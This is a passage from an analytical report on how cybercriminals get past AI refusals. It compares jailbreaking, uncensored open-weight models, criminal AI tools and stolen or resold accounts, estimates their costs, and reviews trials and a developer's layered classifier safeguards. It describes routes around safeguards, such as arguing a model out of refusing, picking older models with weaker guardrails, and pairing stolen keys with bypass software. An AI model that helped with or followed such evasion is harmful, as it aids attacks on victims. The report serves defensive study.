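### What the trade says about refusals

People's willingness to pay for these tools is some evidence that refusals hinder the buyers, as with the trade in fake nude images. Rapid7 considers the demand real, though it found many of the products short-lived or deceptive.

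The size of the demand is uncertain. On its website, Kriminal's seller claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. Even if these figures were not inflated, most users can't have done much serious work with it. WormGPT 4's Telegram channel had 571 subscribers, some of whom may have been journalists or security researchers. Not every user is a criminal. Sancho and colleagues thought Xanthorox's uncensored role-play might appeal to people with no interest in hacking.

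Forum discussion of these tools had been declining since early 2024, and ReliaQuest reported in 2026 that criminals were considering them less often. Cisco Talos thought that widespread fraud by sellers was one reason many criminals had gone back to jailbreaking legitimate models. If so, the fraud helps keep criminals on services where developers can refuse their requests and close their accounts.

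Four of the ten listings with feedback in the Malla study kept receiving good reviews, and three of those four were for services that had done well in the code tests. But none of the listing pages included reports of scams, even for WormGPT and FraudGPT. Cheated buyers had complained in other threads, so someone who read only a listing could easily have missed the warnings.

A weak market for criminal-built tools does not prove that safeguards work. Criminals may be ignoring these tools because they are bad, or because guarded models already help enough, as those models did for most of the attackers in the recovered logs.

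Security companies have a commercial interest in making these tools sound dangerous. Trellix described APEX AI as "nation-state-grade" in a heading, although it could not verify that the tool consistently worked as advertised. Unit 42 described a few simple programs and the membership figures of two Telegram channels, then concluded that attackers were using malicious models. ThreatDown's article on Kriminal ends with an advertisement for a longer report, which warns readers that they have six months to prepare.

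Alarm about criminal AI tools can help their sellers. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* calls a video of Xanthorox an advertising stunt and says alarmist security blogs added to the tool's mystique.

The companies' findings are easier to trust when they make the threat sound smaller, because the companies sell security products. Trend Micro's researchers called Xanthorox "somewhat underwhelming", and ThreatDown found that Kriminal owned almost nothing it sold.

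Sancho and colleagues thought sellers relied on commercial models because the models they could run themselves were not good enough. The release of GLM-5.3 has weakened that reason. A seller with enough customers to pay for the hardware could now offer a strong model that no developer can patch or switch off. Luciferus may be an early attempt at this, but one untested piece of malware is not enough to judge its quality.

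## How attackers weigh jailbreaks, uncensored models, criminal tools and stolen accounts

When a model refuses to help, a criminal can jailbreak it, run an uncensored model, buy a criminal-built tool or use somebody else's account. These routes differ in cost, effectiveness and the risk of being cheated or caught.

| Route | Capability | Money | Effort | Reliability | Risk of being cheated | Risk of being identified |
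|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking a guarded model | Best models on general sale | Normal price | Rewording requests and replacing expired jailbreaks | Uneven, because refusals can return at any time | Low | High, because the developer sees the account and the requests |
| Running an uncensored model | Several months behind, and weaker over long attacks | Free to download, but large models need costly computers | Setting it up and correcting its mistakes | No refusals or bans, but more failures on hard tasks | Low, apart from a few infected downloads | Low on a private machine, higher on a rented service |
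| Buying a criminal-built tool | No better than the model behind it | $8 to $300 a month | Little | Poor, since many tools soon stop working | High | Moderate, because the seller can read the requests |
| Using a stolen or resold account | Same as the guarded model | Far below the normal price | Same as jailbreaking, plus replacing lost accounts | Lasts until the owner or developer notices | High | Lower with the developer, but a reseller can read the requests |

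Criminals can also combine these routes. Someone with a stolen account, for example, still needs a jailbreak for openly malicious work.

### The cost of one usable result

A simple formula makes the routes easier to compare. It gives the average cost, K, of one usable result, such as a working program or a convincing message:

K = F / (n(1 − f)) + (p + wt) / s + qL

The first part covers the amount F that a criminal spends on an account, a tool or a computer before starting. That purchase yields n results. If the seller has a chance f of delivering nothing, the criminal has to buy 1/(1 − f) times on average to get something that works. A one-in-two chance of being cheated therefore doubles the average outlay.

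The second part is the cost of the work. Each attempt costs its price, p, plus t hours of the criminal's time at w dollars an hour. If an attempt succeeds with probability s, the criminal needs 1/s attempts on average, so each success with a method that works one time in four costs, on average, four times as much as a single attempt. The last part is the chance q that a result leads to a ban or exposure, multiplied by the loss L if that happens.

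| Term | Meaning | Effect of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| F | Fixed outlay | Identity checks raise it for guarded models |
| n | Results the outlay yields | Bans and fixes for jailbreaks lower it |
| f | Chance that the seller delivers nothing | Little direct effect, though a seller whose accounts are closed may keep customers' money |
| p | Price per attempt | None |
| w | Value of an hour | None |
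| t | Hours per attempt | Refusals raise it, because the criminal has to reword requests or argue |
| s | Chance of success | Refusal training and filters lower it |
| q | Chance of a ban or exposure per result | Account monitoring raises it |
| L | Loss from a ban or exposure | Small if the developer only closes an account, large if the police get involved |

Access rules can also reduce s to zero, as they did for the criminal who tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. The developer's safeguards don't change any of these terms for someone running an uncensored model on a private machine.

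Agents reduce t because they can work unsupervised for hours. Anthropic argues that agents lower the skill and labour each campaign needs while leaving the possible gains much the same. If a refusal forces a person to step in, that step then makes up a larger share of the remaining effort. This supports the argument by Hughes and colleagues that even weak guardrails interfere with automation.

Some attackers avoid this by dealing with refusals once, in advance. Cisco Talos describes a toolkit called Hephaestus, whose operators designed it so that individual requests to the model looked harmless. The toolkit ran several campaigns over months, mainly against targets in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no evidence that the model ever refused a request. With each new victim, the operators' initial effort to avoid refusals was spread over more results.

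### An example with measured prices

AISI compared the cost of running closed and open-weight models on its narrow hacking tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a second comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The institute counted only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so s is 1 for all four models.

Suppose a criminal wants to complete a number of such tasks and values their time at $20 an hour. Each task takes half an hour of the criminal's time. With Opus 4.6, refusals add another hour per task, and each task carries a 2 per cent chance of a ban that would cost $100. An uncensored GLM-5.2 takes ten hours to set up and then never refuses. These numbers are assumptions, and only the prices per task come from AISI.

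| Cost per task | Opus 4.6 if it never refused | Opus 4.6 with refusals | GLM-5.2, for 10 tasks | GLM-5.2, for 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up (assumed) | $0 | $0 | $20.00 | $2.00 |
| Price per task (AISI) | $15.17 | $15.17 | $6.12 | $6.12 |
| Working time (assumed) | $10.00 | $30.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Expected loss from a ban (assumed) | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $27.17 | $47.17 | $36.12 | $18.12 |

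Refusals add $20 per task to the cost of using Opus 4.6, but a criminal with ten tasks can avoid part of that by switching to GLM-5.2. This costs $36.12 per task, $8.95 more than Opus 4.6 would have cost without refusals. For a criminal with 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 would be cheaper than Opus 4.6 even without refusals, so the refusals add no cost. On these assumptions, GLM-5.2 becomes cheaper than Opus 4.6 without refusals at 19 tasks, and DeepSeek V4-Pro becomes cheaper than Opus 4.5 at 15.

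The results depend heavily on setup time. If setup took five hours instead of ten, GLM-5.2 would be cheaper from the tenth task. AISI also used the prices that developers advertise for their own services, and warned that the open-weight models may actually cost more or less to run. A criminal with an uncensored copy would have to run it elsewhere, perhaps at a higher price.

### The most a refusal can cost

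As the example illustrates, a refusal can add no more to an attacker's burden, in money, time and risk, than switching to the best unguarded substitute would. If the substitute is already less of a burden than the guarded model, refusals add nothing. Once the attacker has a reason to switch, making refusals stricter does not increase the burden any further.

This gives the third view its strongest support, but only for work that the substitute can do. Suppose GLM-5.2 succeeded at a harder task only a quarter of the time, while Opus 4.6 still always succeeded. For the criminal with 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 would then cost $66.48 per result, and it would make sense to stay with Opus 4.6 despite the refusals. GLM-5.2 would have to succeed about 64 per cent of the time to match the cost per result of an Opus 4.6 that never refused. Refusals are therefore most useful as a safeguard on tasks that open-weight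 models often fail.

A model's low price does not always make up for its failures. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, a full-length run cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. But those runs may not be 70 independent chances of success, because a model that lacks a necessary skill may get stuck at the same step every time.

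These prices hardly matter to someone like the criminal who attacked the AI companies. According to Anthropic, that attacker had earlier stolen about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and hoped to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it. An attacker with that much at stake cares far more about which model can finish the job without getting them caught.

Refusals can still prevent a crime when the result isn't worth much. If each of the ten tasks would bring in $30, the criminal could make a small profit with an Opus 4.6 that never refused. With refusals, the criminal would lose money using either model, and the sensible choice would be to give up. The refusals would reduce the criminal's profit by only $2.83 per task, but they would spare the victims altogether. If each task were worth $300, the criminal would switch to GLM-5.2.

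### An operator who stopped arguing

One Spanish-speaking operator in the logs that Talos examined had built an agent to find flaws in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram, apparently to steal cryptocurrency. A guarded model refused to help. The operator spent a lot of time trying to persuade it, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly.

The agent then probed a list of apps by itself and reported what it found. In at least one case it copied an app's database, which contained more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records, and prepared a withdrawal. Some of the flaws were basic, such as a developer setting that let the agent skip the login. A weaker model was probably good enough for targets like these.

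The operator lost time arguing and then also had to pay for the substitute, so the refusals were a bigger setback than the limit suggests. The limit applies to people who know what the alternatives cost and switch as soon as it makes sense. Someone who has switched once can start with the uncensored model next time, and refusals will then hinder them much less. Talos did not report how long the argument lasted, so it is hard to say how much the refusals hindered the operator even the first time.

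The operator of the traffic-flooding tool, by contrast, kept arguing with the same model, and may not have known how to set up another one or that uncensored models existed. For such people, switching to a substitute takes a lot of initial effort, and refusals can keep slowing them down for as long as they need help.

### Choosing a model with weaker safeguards

The best substitute for a well-guarded model may be an older model from the same company. The suspected Gentlemen ransomware affiliate who talked Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of a refusal used that model to break into six organisations in June 2026, including an Australian energy utility. In *Security briefing*, written for the security company Sysdig, Morin (2026) says the affiliate probably chose this model over a more advanced one "to avoid tighter safety guardrails".

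This motive is only a guess, as Help Net Security's fuller account of the case gives no reason for the choice. Sonnet models are cheaper than Anthropic's larger Opus models, and the affiliate may have found Sonnet 4.6 good enough. The model could rank a victim's databases by importance and copy them, but it also made mistakes. At the utility, it edited the settings of a firewall, a device that controls traffic into a network, and the firewall then became unreachable. Elsewhere it left labels that could have alerted the victims. A cheaper or more compliant model can therefore make an attacker more likely to be exposed.

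The Aur0ra gang also used an older model, Sonnet 4.5. Infosecurity Magazine dates the gang's AI-assisted attacks on ten victims to between 8 April and 26 May 2026, although Opus 4.6 had been available since February. Here too, the reason could have been price, habit or the coding tool's settings.

Better evidence comes from an AI developer rather than ordinary criminals. Anthropic found that Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, had tried to collect answers about hacking from Claude Fable to help train its own models. Fable's safeguards made the answers much less useful, and Zhipu eventually gave up. Its employees moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". Zhipu had plenty of money and skilled staff, but it still switched models rather than keep trying to get past Fable's safeguards.

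Strict safeguards on the newest model can therefore send attackers to the same developer's older ones. Unlike the makers of open-weight models, the developer can add newer filters to the old models or withdraw them. But withdrawing a model also affects honest customers who rely on it, and attackers can switch to another company's models.

### The trade in stolen access

Criminals also save money by using accounts that other people pay for. According to Anthropic, anyone who gets hold of someone else's access can sell it or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and the activity appears to come from the owner. Anthropic found that stealing such access had become the only aim of several criminal groups.

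The thieves mostly take API keys and session tokens. A session token is the piece of data that keeps someone logged in to a website, so a thief who copies it can often use the account without a password. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a collection of data stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and released on Telegram in August 2026. It contained thousands of unexpired tokens for major technology and AI services, along with dozens of working API keys.

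Many keys are easy to find because their owners have left them in public code or in files open to the internet. In under seven weeks in spring 2026, one operation collected 2,975 working keys and other credentials from 1,742 machines, including keys for OpenAI, Google Gemini and Anthropic. Help Net Security reports that the operator built the operation's scanner with Codex and Claude Code, which both run on models with guardrails.

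Some thieves sell stolen accounts to middlemen. Trellix found a forum member who used an automated program to buy stolen Claude sessions at all hours. The buyer paid 50 cents for a basic subscription with hardly any of its allowance left, and up to $35 for the most expensive subscription with at least half left. Google described a group that collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*.

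Resellers then offer access far below the official price. Trellix found one that claimed to charge 65 per cent less, and Kirk saw discounts of 70 to 90 per cent. Some of this access comes from free credits rather than stolen accounts. A service called Poison Claude opened accounts to collect the $100 credits that Amazon gives new cloud customers, then passed its own customers' requests to Claude. A mistake by its operators revealed nearly 900 active users.

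The size of this market is a poor guide to how many criminals use guarded models. Kirk notes that some buyers may not realise they are breaking the rules, and thinks it highly likely that people in China use resellers to reach American models unavailable there. Many customers probably just want cheap help with their work.

Stolen accounts can cost their owners a lot of money. One software architect was billed $25,000 for use he had not authorised, and an organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million before it stopped the fraud. Large bills attract attention, so a thief who uses a stolen key for expensive attacks may lose it sooner.

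Developers try to shorten the life of stolen access. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Warning* (2026) reports that Anthropic told customers in August 2026 that malware was stealing their logged-in sessions and using up their allowances. According to the OECD's *Infostealer Malware Hijacks Anthropic Claude AI Sessions, Causing Financial Harm* (2026), Anthropic revoked access, removed payment methods and refunded the victims. This lowers n for whoever bought the session. However, developers do not always cut off access quickly. Anthropic found that a French-speaking political hacker had run a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys and got into at least 14 organisations.

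### What a stolen account hides

A stolen account hides a criminal because the developer's records show only the account's owner. The French-speaking hacker also switched between keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal use. If the criminal buys access through a reseller, investigators may have to trace the request through the account's owner, the reseller and perhaps a middleman.

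The refusals stay in place because neither the model's training nor the developer's filters normally depend on who owns the account. The reseller that charged 65 per cent less also promised to add no restrictions of its own, but it had no control over the AI company's filters.

In the formula, a stolen account reduces p and often L, but leaves t and s almost unchanged. The criminal in the example would save the $15.17 that each task costs on Opus 4.6, but would still lose $20 worth of time to refusals. They would also have to keep replacing accounts as the owners noticed the charges. A ban that would otherwise have cost them $100 might cost only the few dollars needed to buy another session.

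Accounts with special permission are an exception. If a developer relaxes its safeguards for a vetted security team, a criminal who steals that team's account gets fewer refusals as well as a false identity. This helps explain why the forum seller ReliaQuest found was asking high prices for such accounts.

Buyers also have to trust the reseller. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports that the service's operator could see every customer's requests. Anthropic found that resellers often save their customers' conversations and that some sell them to companies that train AI models. A criminal who uses a reseller to avoid Anthropic's monitoring could therefore leave a record of the crime with the reseller and with any company that buys its data.

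Some resellers that advertise Claude do not provide it at all. Anthropic described a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a worse model. The group's software also stole customers' own Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers.

Developers can ask for proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale. Anthropic does this and bans accounts that fail the check. The checks should make it harder to run hundreds of fake accounts. They are less useful against a key stolen from a real company, because the company can pass the check and the thief can keep using the key until someone replaces it.

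### Microsoft's case against resellers

A developer can also sue resellers. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how members collected customers' publicly exposed credentials, used them to get into AI services and resold the access. Buyers used it to make sexual images, including some of celebrities who had not consented.

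Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* summarises Microsoft's allegation that the group combined stolen API keys with technical ways around the service's restrictions. Some members allegedly wrote the software, while others adapted it and sold access to customers, who received detailed instructions. Microsoft also alleged that one defendant controlled both stolen keys and source code for the software. The group was in effect selling access to other people's accounts together with a way around the refusals that still applied to them.

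The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on. When the case became public in January 2025, people in the group's channels speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and some turned on one another. Several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. Someone published the lawyers' personal information. The following month, Microsoft named four defendants, who lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

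The case raised L for the group much more than a ban would have, because a banned reseller can get another key, while a named defendant may lose money in court and face prosecution. Microsoft took the group's reaction as a sign of a strong deterrent effect, but gave no figures on how many sellers or customers stopped. By 2026 resellers were advertising openly on forums and Telegram. The threat also depends on where people live. A judgment from Virginia may have little effect on a defendant in Iran, but Microsoft had also identified two members in Illinois and Florida, whose names it withheld to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

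## Whether refusals or lack of skill hold criminals back

A refusal hinders a criminal only if the criminal could have used the answer. Many criminals have had poor results from AI. This may be because the models refuse to give them what they need, or because the criminals lack the skill to use what they get. If lack of skill is the main obstacle, stricter refusals would prevent little crime.

The explanations lead to different predictions:

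| Who is using what | If refusals are the main obstacle | If lack of skill is the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with a guarded model | Do badly | Do badly |
| Novices with an unguarded model | Do much better | Still do badly |
| Experts with a guarded model | Do fairly well, because they know how to avoid refusals | Do well |
| Experts with an unguarded model | Do better, and save the time they spent on refusals | Do about as well as before |

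Whether refusals or lack of skill hold criminals back, novices would do badly with guarded models and experts would do well, since experts are better at both phrasing requests that avoid refusals and using the output. The two explanations lead to clearly different predictions only for unguarded models, and most of the published evidence comes from people using guarded ones.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

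*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators found the accounts. The paper excludes accounts banned in the same period that lacked enough detail to classify what the user was doing.

The researchers matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, which produced 13,873 observations. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together the threat the person seemed to pose, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible harm. Because the score is a sum rather than a product, someone who wrote working malware could score fairly high without any known victim. The score measures how much an account should worry defenders, not whether an attack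 would succeed.

According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), 560 of the accounts studied, or 67.3 per cent, used AI to prepare attacks, such as by writing malware. Only 54 used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Users asked for less help with phishing and more with finding accounts inside networks they had already entered. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Claude also improved during the year. The risk score includes the model's contribution, so a stronger model could raise it even if users' requests stayed the same.

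Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. After removing skill from the risk score to avoid counting it twice, Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score, so skill accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation. The least skilled used about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20.

Guru and colleagues concluded that the line between low-risk and high-risk actors is "no longer technical skill but orchestration". They use "orchestration" to mean building a system in which AI links the stages of an attack and carries them out with little supervision. Their main example is a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. The campaign received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about the same number as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because the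 attackers had connected Claude Code to ordinary hacking tools and let it run much of the operation.

The way Anthropic chose the accounts probably makes beginners and experts look more alike than they are, which weakens the apparent link between skill and risk. A beginner who asked for one clumsy piece of malware and left would be unlikely to provide enough detail for the analysis, so the beginners in the sample were probably unusually persistent. The most careful experts may also be missing, because Anthropic never caught them. Skill is also hard to judge from a record in which Claude does most of the technical work.

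Orchestrating a system of agents that can break into a network is itself a skill, which requires knowing how to program and what a break-in involves. Anthropic later noted that anyone can download software that reproduces much of the November campaign's setup, so this skill may be getting less scarce.

### Why Cisco Talos reached a different conclusion

Cisco Talos concluded from the logs of attackers' coding assistants that a person's existing skill "largely determines" how much they get out of AI. Unskilled users built malicious projects that technically worked but did little, and could not improve them. Skilled users built effective systems for breaking into networks or for finding previously unknown flaws one after another.

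Anthropic's score measured how worrying an account looked, while Talos judged the quality of what people built. A beginner with a crude password stealer could therefore get a high score from Anthropic and still seem unimpressive to Talos. Talos also inferred people's skill from the same logs that showed their results, so it may sometimes have taken a failed project as a sign of a novice.

Criminals also need skills other than programming. Talos rated the bulk-email operator as intermediate to advanced at running mail systems but novice to intermediate at writing software. It also judged the French-speaking password thief to be better at running break-ins than at developing the tools for them. The thief's AI-built software scanned 9,180 machines, according to Axios. In both cases AI made up for weak programming, while the operator knew what to do with the program.

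### Sophisticated attacks and their attackers

Many of the attackers in Anthropic's cases were fairly sophisticated, although the company wrote in September 2026 that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The Russian espionage operation matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, an established hacking group. Another operation involved two Chinese undergraduates and found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month. One of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The French-speaking political hacker who ran a campaign on stolen API keys had a custom-built scanner and exploited an undocumented weakness in the website software WordPress. Claude helped develop that attack, so it is hard to say how much of the expertise was the hacker's own.

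Anthropic's more detailed claim is easier to defend. It wrote that a year earlier, such campaigns "would have required many skilled operators and specialist knowledge". One skilled person can now do work that used to take a team, which is a big change but doesn't mean an unskilled person can do it too. The OALABS case, in which the attacker often let Claude choose the method, supports the broader claim better than most of Anthropic's own examples.

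Expert Insights' *AI-Augmented Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Across 55 Countries* (2026) describes a campaign that Amazon's security researchers investigated in early 2026. A Russian-speaking criminal with limited skill used commercial AI tools to get into more than 600 network security devices in under six weeks. The criminal used no newly discovered flaws and relied on weak passwords with no second login check. AI made this simple attack much larger but no more sophisticated, and the criminal showed little ability against better-defended systems.

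### Trials with novices

Controlled trials give better evidence on skill, because the researchers decide who gets AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one that AISI commissioned from the research institution RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and others with a technical background, attempted hacking challenges that made up three complete attacks. Half could use leading chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest worked without AI.

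AI raised the completion rate for the easiest attack by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Hardly anyone finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Most of these differences were small enough to be due to chance. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack, which Aguirre and colleagues attribute to some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue.

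Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40 per cent of those, or about a fifth of everyone with AI, needed three or more follow-up requests. Aguirre and colleagues say this made participants less efficient. But no group used a model without safeguards, so the trial can't show how many more people would have succeeded without refusals. The people who met the most refusals may also have got furthest.

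Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, came closer to testing skill alone. They divided eight simple hacking tasks into steps and found that models from mid-2025 rarely refused the individual steps. Then 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks, some with AI-written code and others with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71).

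A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, was less conclusive. It estimated that someone with the code had a 59 per cent chance of doing better than someone without it, with a confidence interval of 46 to 72 per cent. A chance of 50 per cent would mean the code made no difference. With only eight tasks, this analysis could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Weaker participants gained the most. Among people who worked both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47 per cent of the gap to the top performers on average. Some of this gain could be luck, because people who do badly on one attempt often do better on the next. Even so, getting one step further is a small gain for someone who already has the code. In 2025, lack of skill seems to have held novices back even when refusals did not.

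### What changed once agents did the work

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND's researchers repeated their challenges with an agent, Claude Code, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck. In the original trial, people had eight hours and a chatbot, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges.

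The follow-up used newer models as well as an agent, so it can't show how much each contributed. One model also saved time by using progress that another had left on a target. Nobody was defending the machines, and models may refuse less often in an exercise than when asked to attack a real company. Still, lack of skill alone now seems unlikely to stop a novice from breaking into a similar machine. Sperisen and colleagues expect unskilled people to be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already.

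Skill still seems to matter on networks too difficult for an agent working alone. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 people with experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They paired people with similar experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an agent. Everyone then had eight hours to attack a copy of the same simulated company network.

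The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it rarely interrupted this kind of work for safety reasons. The trial therefore gives some idea of what experienced people gain when refusals are rare:

| | Average score for flaws found | Reached the internal network |
|---|---|---|
| 20 testers without AI | 26.75 | 3 of 20 |
| 20 testers with the agent | 65.95 | 13 of 20 |
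| The agent alone, in one run | 76 | No |

The agent by itself outscored the average tester in both groups but never got past the outer part of the network. It kept working on one application, where it found many flaws but no way further in. When one tester's agent got stuck on the same application, the tester told it to try another, and it then reached the internal network.

The testers directed their agents often, intervening 1,131 times in all, or about once every eight or nine minutes each. When one agent reported that it had run out of options, its tester told it to keep looking, and it eventually found a way in. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped. Anyone can tell an agent to keep going, but deciding which target to abandon probably takes some experience. Yu and colleagues did not include complete beginners, so they could not measure how much that experience helped.

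Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports a similar pattern in a hacking contest run by Hack The Box, where 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a lot from agents, while less skilled teams had weaker results. The contest did not assign agents to teams at random, so the teams that used them may have differed from the others in other ways.

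These results are consistent if skill matters mainly above a certain level of difficulty, which rises as agents improve. The agent can do all the work on an easy target, so a novice does about as well as an expert. On a harder target the agent gets stuck, and an expert is more likely to know what to try next. Unskilled people could then now be carrying out attacks that used to require skill, as Anthropic says, while skilled people still achieve far more, as Talos says.

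If an agent can now do the whole job, refusals should matter more for novices than they used to. In 2025, a novice refused by a chatbot would often have failed even with its help. With a capable agent, a refusal may be the only thing that stops that person, at least until they find a model that will comply.

### Why the existing evidence cannot settle it

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes the comparison that would show whether refusals or lack of skill hold criminals back. It compares the harm people would do with no AI assistant, with an assistant that has no safeguards, and with the same assistant after its developer adds safeguards.

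The same comparison works for success rates. Let N be the share of people who succeed without AI, U the share with an unguarded model and G the share with the guarded version. The model could help U − N more people succeed, and the safeguards stop U − G of them. The proportion of the model's potential help that safeguards block is therefore:

B = (U − G) / (U − N)

Suppose 10 per cent of novices succeed without AI and 15 per cent with a guarded model. If 50 per cent would succeed with an unguarded model, the safeguards block 35 of the 40 percentage points it would add, or about 88 per cent of the help. If only 17 per cent would succeed, the safeguards block 2 of 7 points, and the main problem is that the novices can't do much with the model or that the model is too weak. A study of guarded models alone would find the same 15 per cent in both cases.

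Banned accounts can't provide a reliable figure for G because they include only people the developer caught. Recovered logs are also incomplete. Open forums have a large share of beginners, which probably makes lack of skill look more common than it is among the criminals who do the most damage.

### Two studies that could

A laboratory trial could measure all three success rates directly. Researchers would recruit novices and experienced testers, then randomly give people in each group no AI, a guarded agent or the same agent with its safeguards switched off. Both agents would need to use the same model because if researchers compared Claude with an uncensored GLM-5.3, for example, they could not tell whether a difference came from the safeguards or from the models' abilities.

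The tasks would take place on an isolated network and should include some openly criminal ones, such as working out which stolen files would bring the largest ransom. A trial of only ordinary security tests would produce few refusals and make safeguards look less important than they are.

Such a trial would have to be much larger than RAND's, which had 157 people. If 20 per cent of people succeed in one group and 38 per cent in another, a gap the size of the one RAND found among novices, researchers need about 96 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Testing three kinds of access at two levels of skill takes six groups, or about 575 people. Even a trial this size would not show how soon real criminals give up, because volunteers in a study have different reasons to persist.

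The second study would compare real crime before and after the release of a strong open-weight model such as GLM-5.3. Researchers would first sort criminals from both open and invitation-only forums by skill, using only their work from before the release, because AI-written code could make a beginner look like an expert afterwards. They would then track the attacks and malicious software linked to each skill group from perhaps a year before the release to a year after. The data would have to come mainly from victims and the companies that investigate break-ins, because no AI developer can see what people do with a private copy.

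Crime changes for many reasons, so a simple rise after the release would prove little. Researchers could compare work that closed models often refuse, such as writing ransomware, with work they already help with, such as building websites for scams. For each skill group, the estimated effect of escaping refusals would be:

E = (change in work that closed models refuse) − (change in work they already help with)

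If novices' ransomware work rose by 40 per cent after the release and their scam websites by 10 per cent, E would be the difference, 30 percentage points. A large E among novices would suggest that refusals had been holding them back. If E were large only among experts, the novices' main problem would more likely be lack of skill.

E might also stay near zero for novices because most of them can't afford the computers that the strongest open-weight models need. Researchers could check this by measuring E again after somebody starts selling cheap access to an uncensored copy. They would also have to allow for defenders, who get the new model at the same time and may use it to fix the flaws that novices would otherwise exploit.

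## Whether stronger safeguards can hold and what they cost defenders

Most of the attackers in the recovered logs only had to talk a model out of refusing. Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had no filter to block requests for help with cyberattacks. The Claude models in the OALABS and Aur0ra cases were older, so they probably had none either. Those cases are good evidence about refusal training but weak evidence about the newest models, to which developers have added several other layers of safeguards.

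### How the layers work together

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for the public, and Mythos is for users Anthropic has vetted. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced version 5.2 of both on 9 November.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 explains how Fable handles a request that may involve hacking:

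1. A small program called a probe reads the model's internal activity and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity.
2. A classifier, which is a separate AI model trained to recognise harmful exchanges, examines what the probe flagged. The two results together determine whether to block the request.
3. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, which may answer it or refuse.

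The classifier receives only what the probe has flagged, so it can correct the probe's false alarms but cannot catch anything the probe missed. Anthropic may still catch these missed requests later, because it keeps all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days by default and searches it for attacks spread over many requests. It bans the accounts it identifies and shares what it learns with other companies and the authorities.

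On hacking tasks, these checks reduce Fable 5.1 almost exactly to the level of Opus 4.8. The underlying model, Mythos 5.1, is far stronger. With its safeguards off, it built complete working attacks in 222 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Chrome. The downloadable GLM-5.3 did so in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's earlier tests. The safeguards therefore restrict access to a capability that criminals could not simply download.

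The stronger safeguards depend heavily on the classifier. Mythos 5.1 accepts unverified claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, according to the system card. The recovered logs show attackers exploiting the same weakness, so the model's own judgement would be a poor substitute if the classifier failed.

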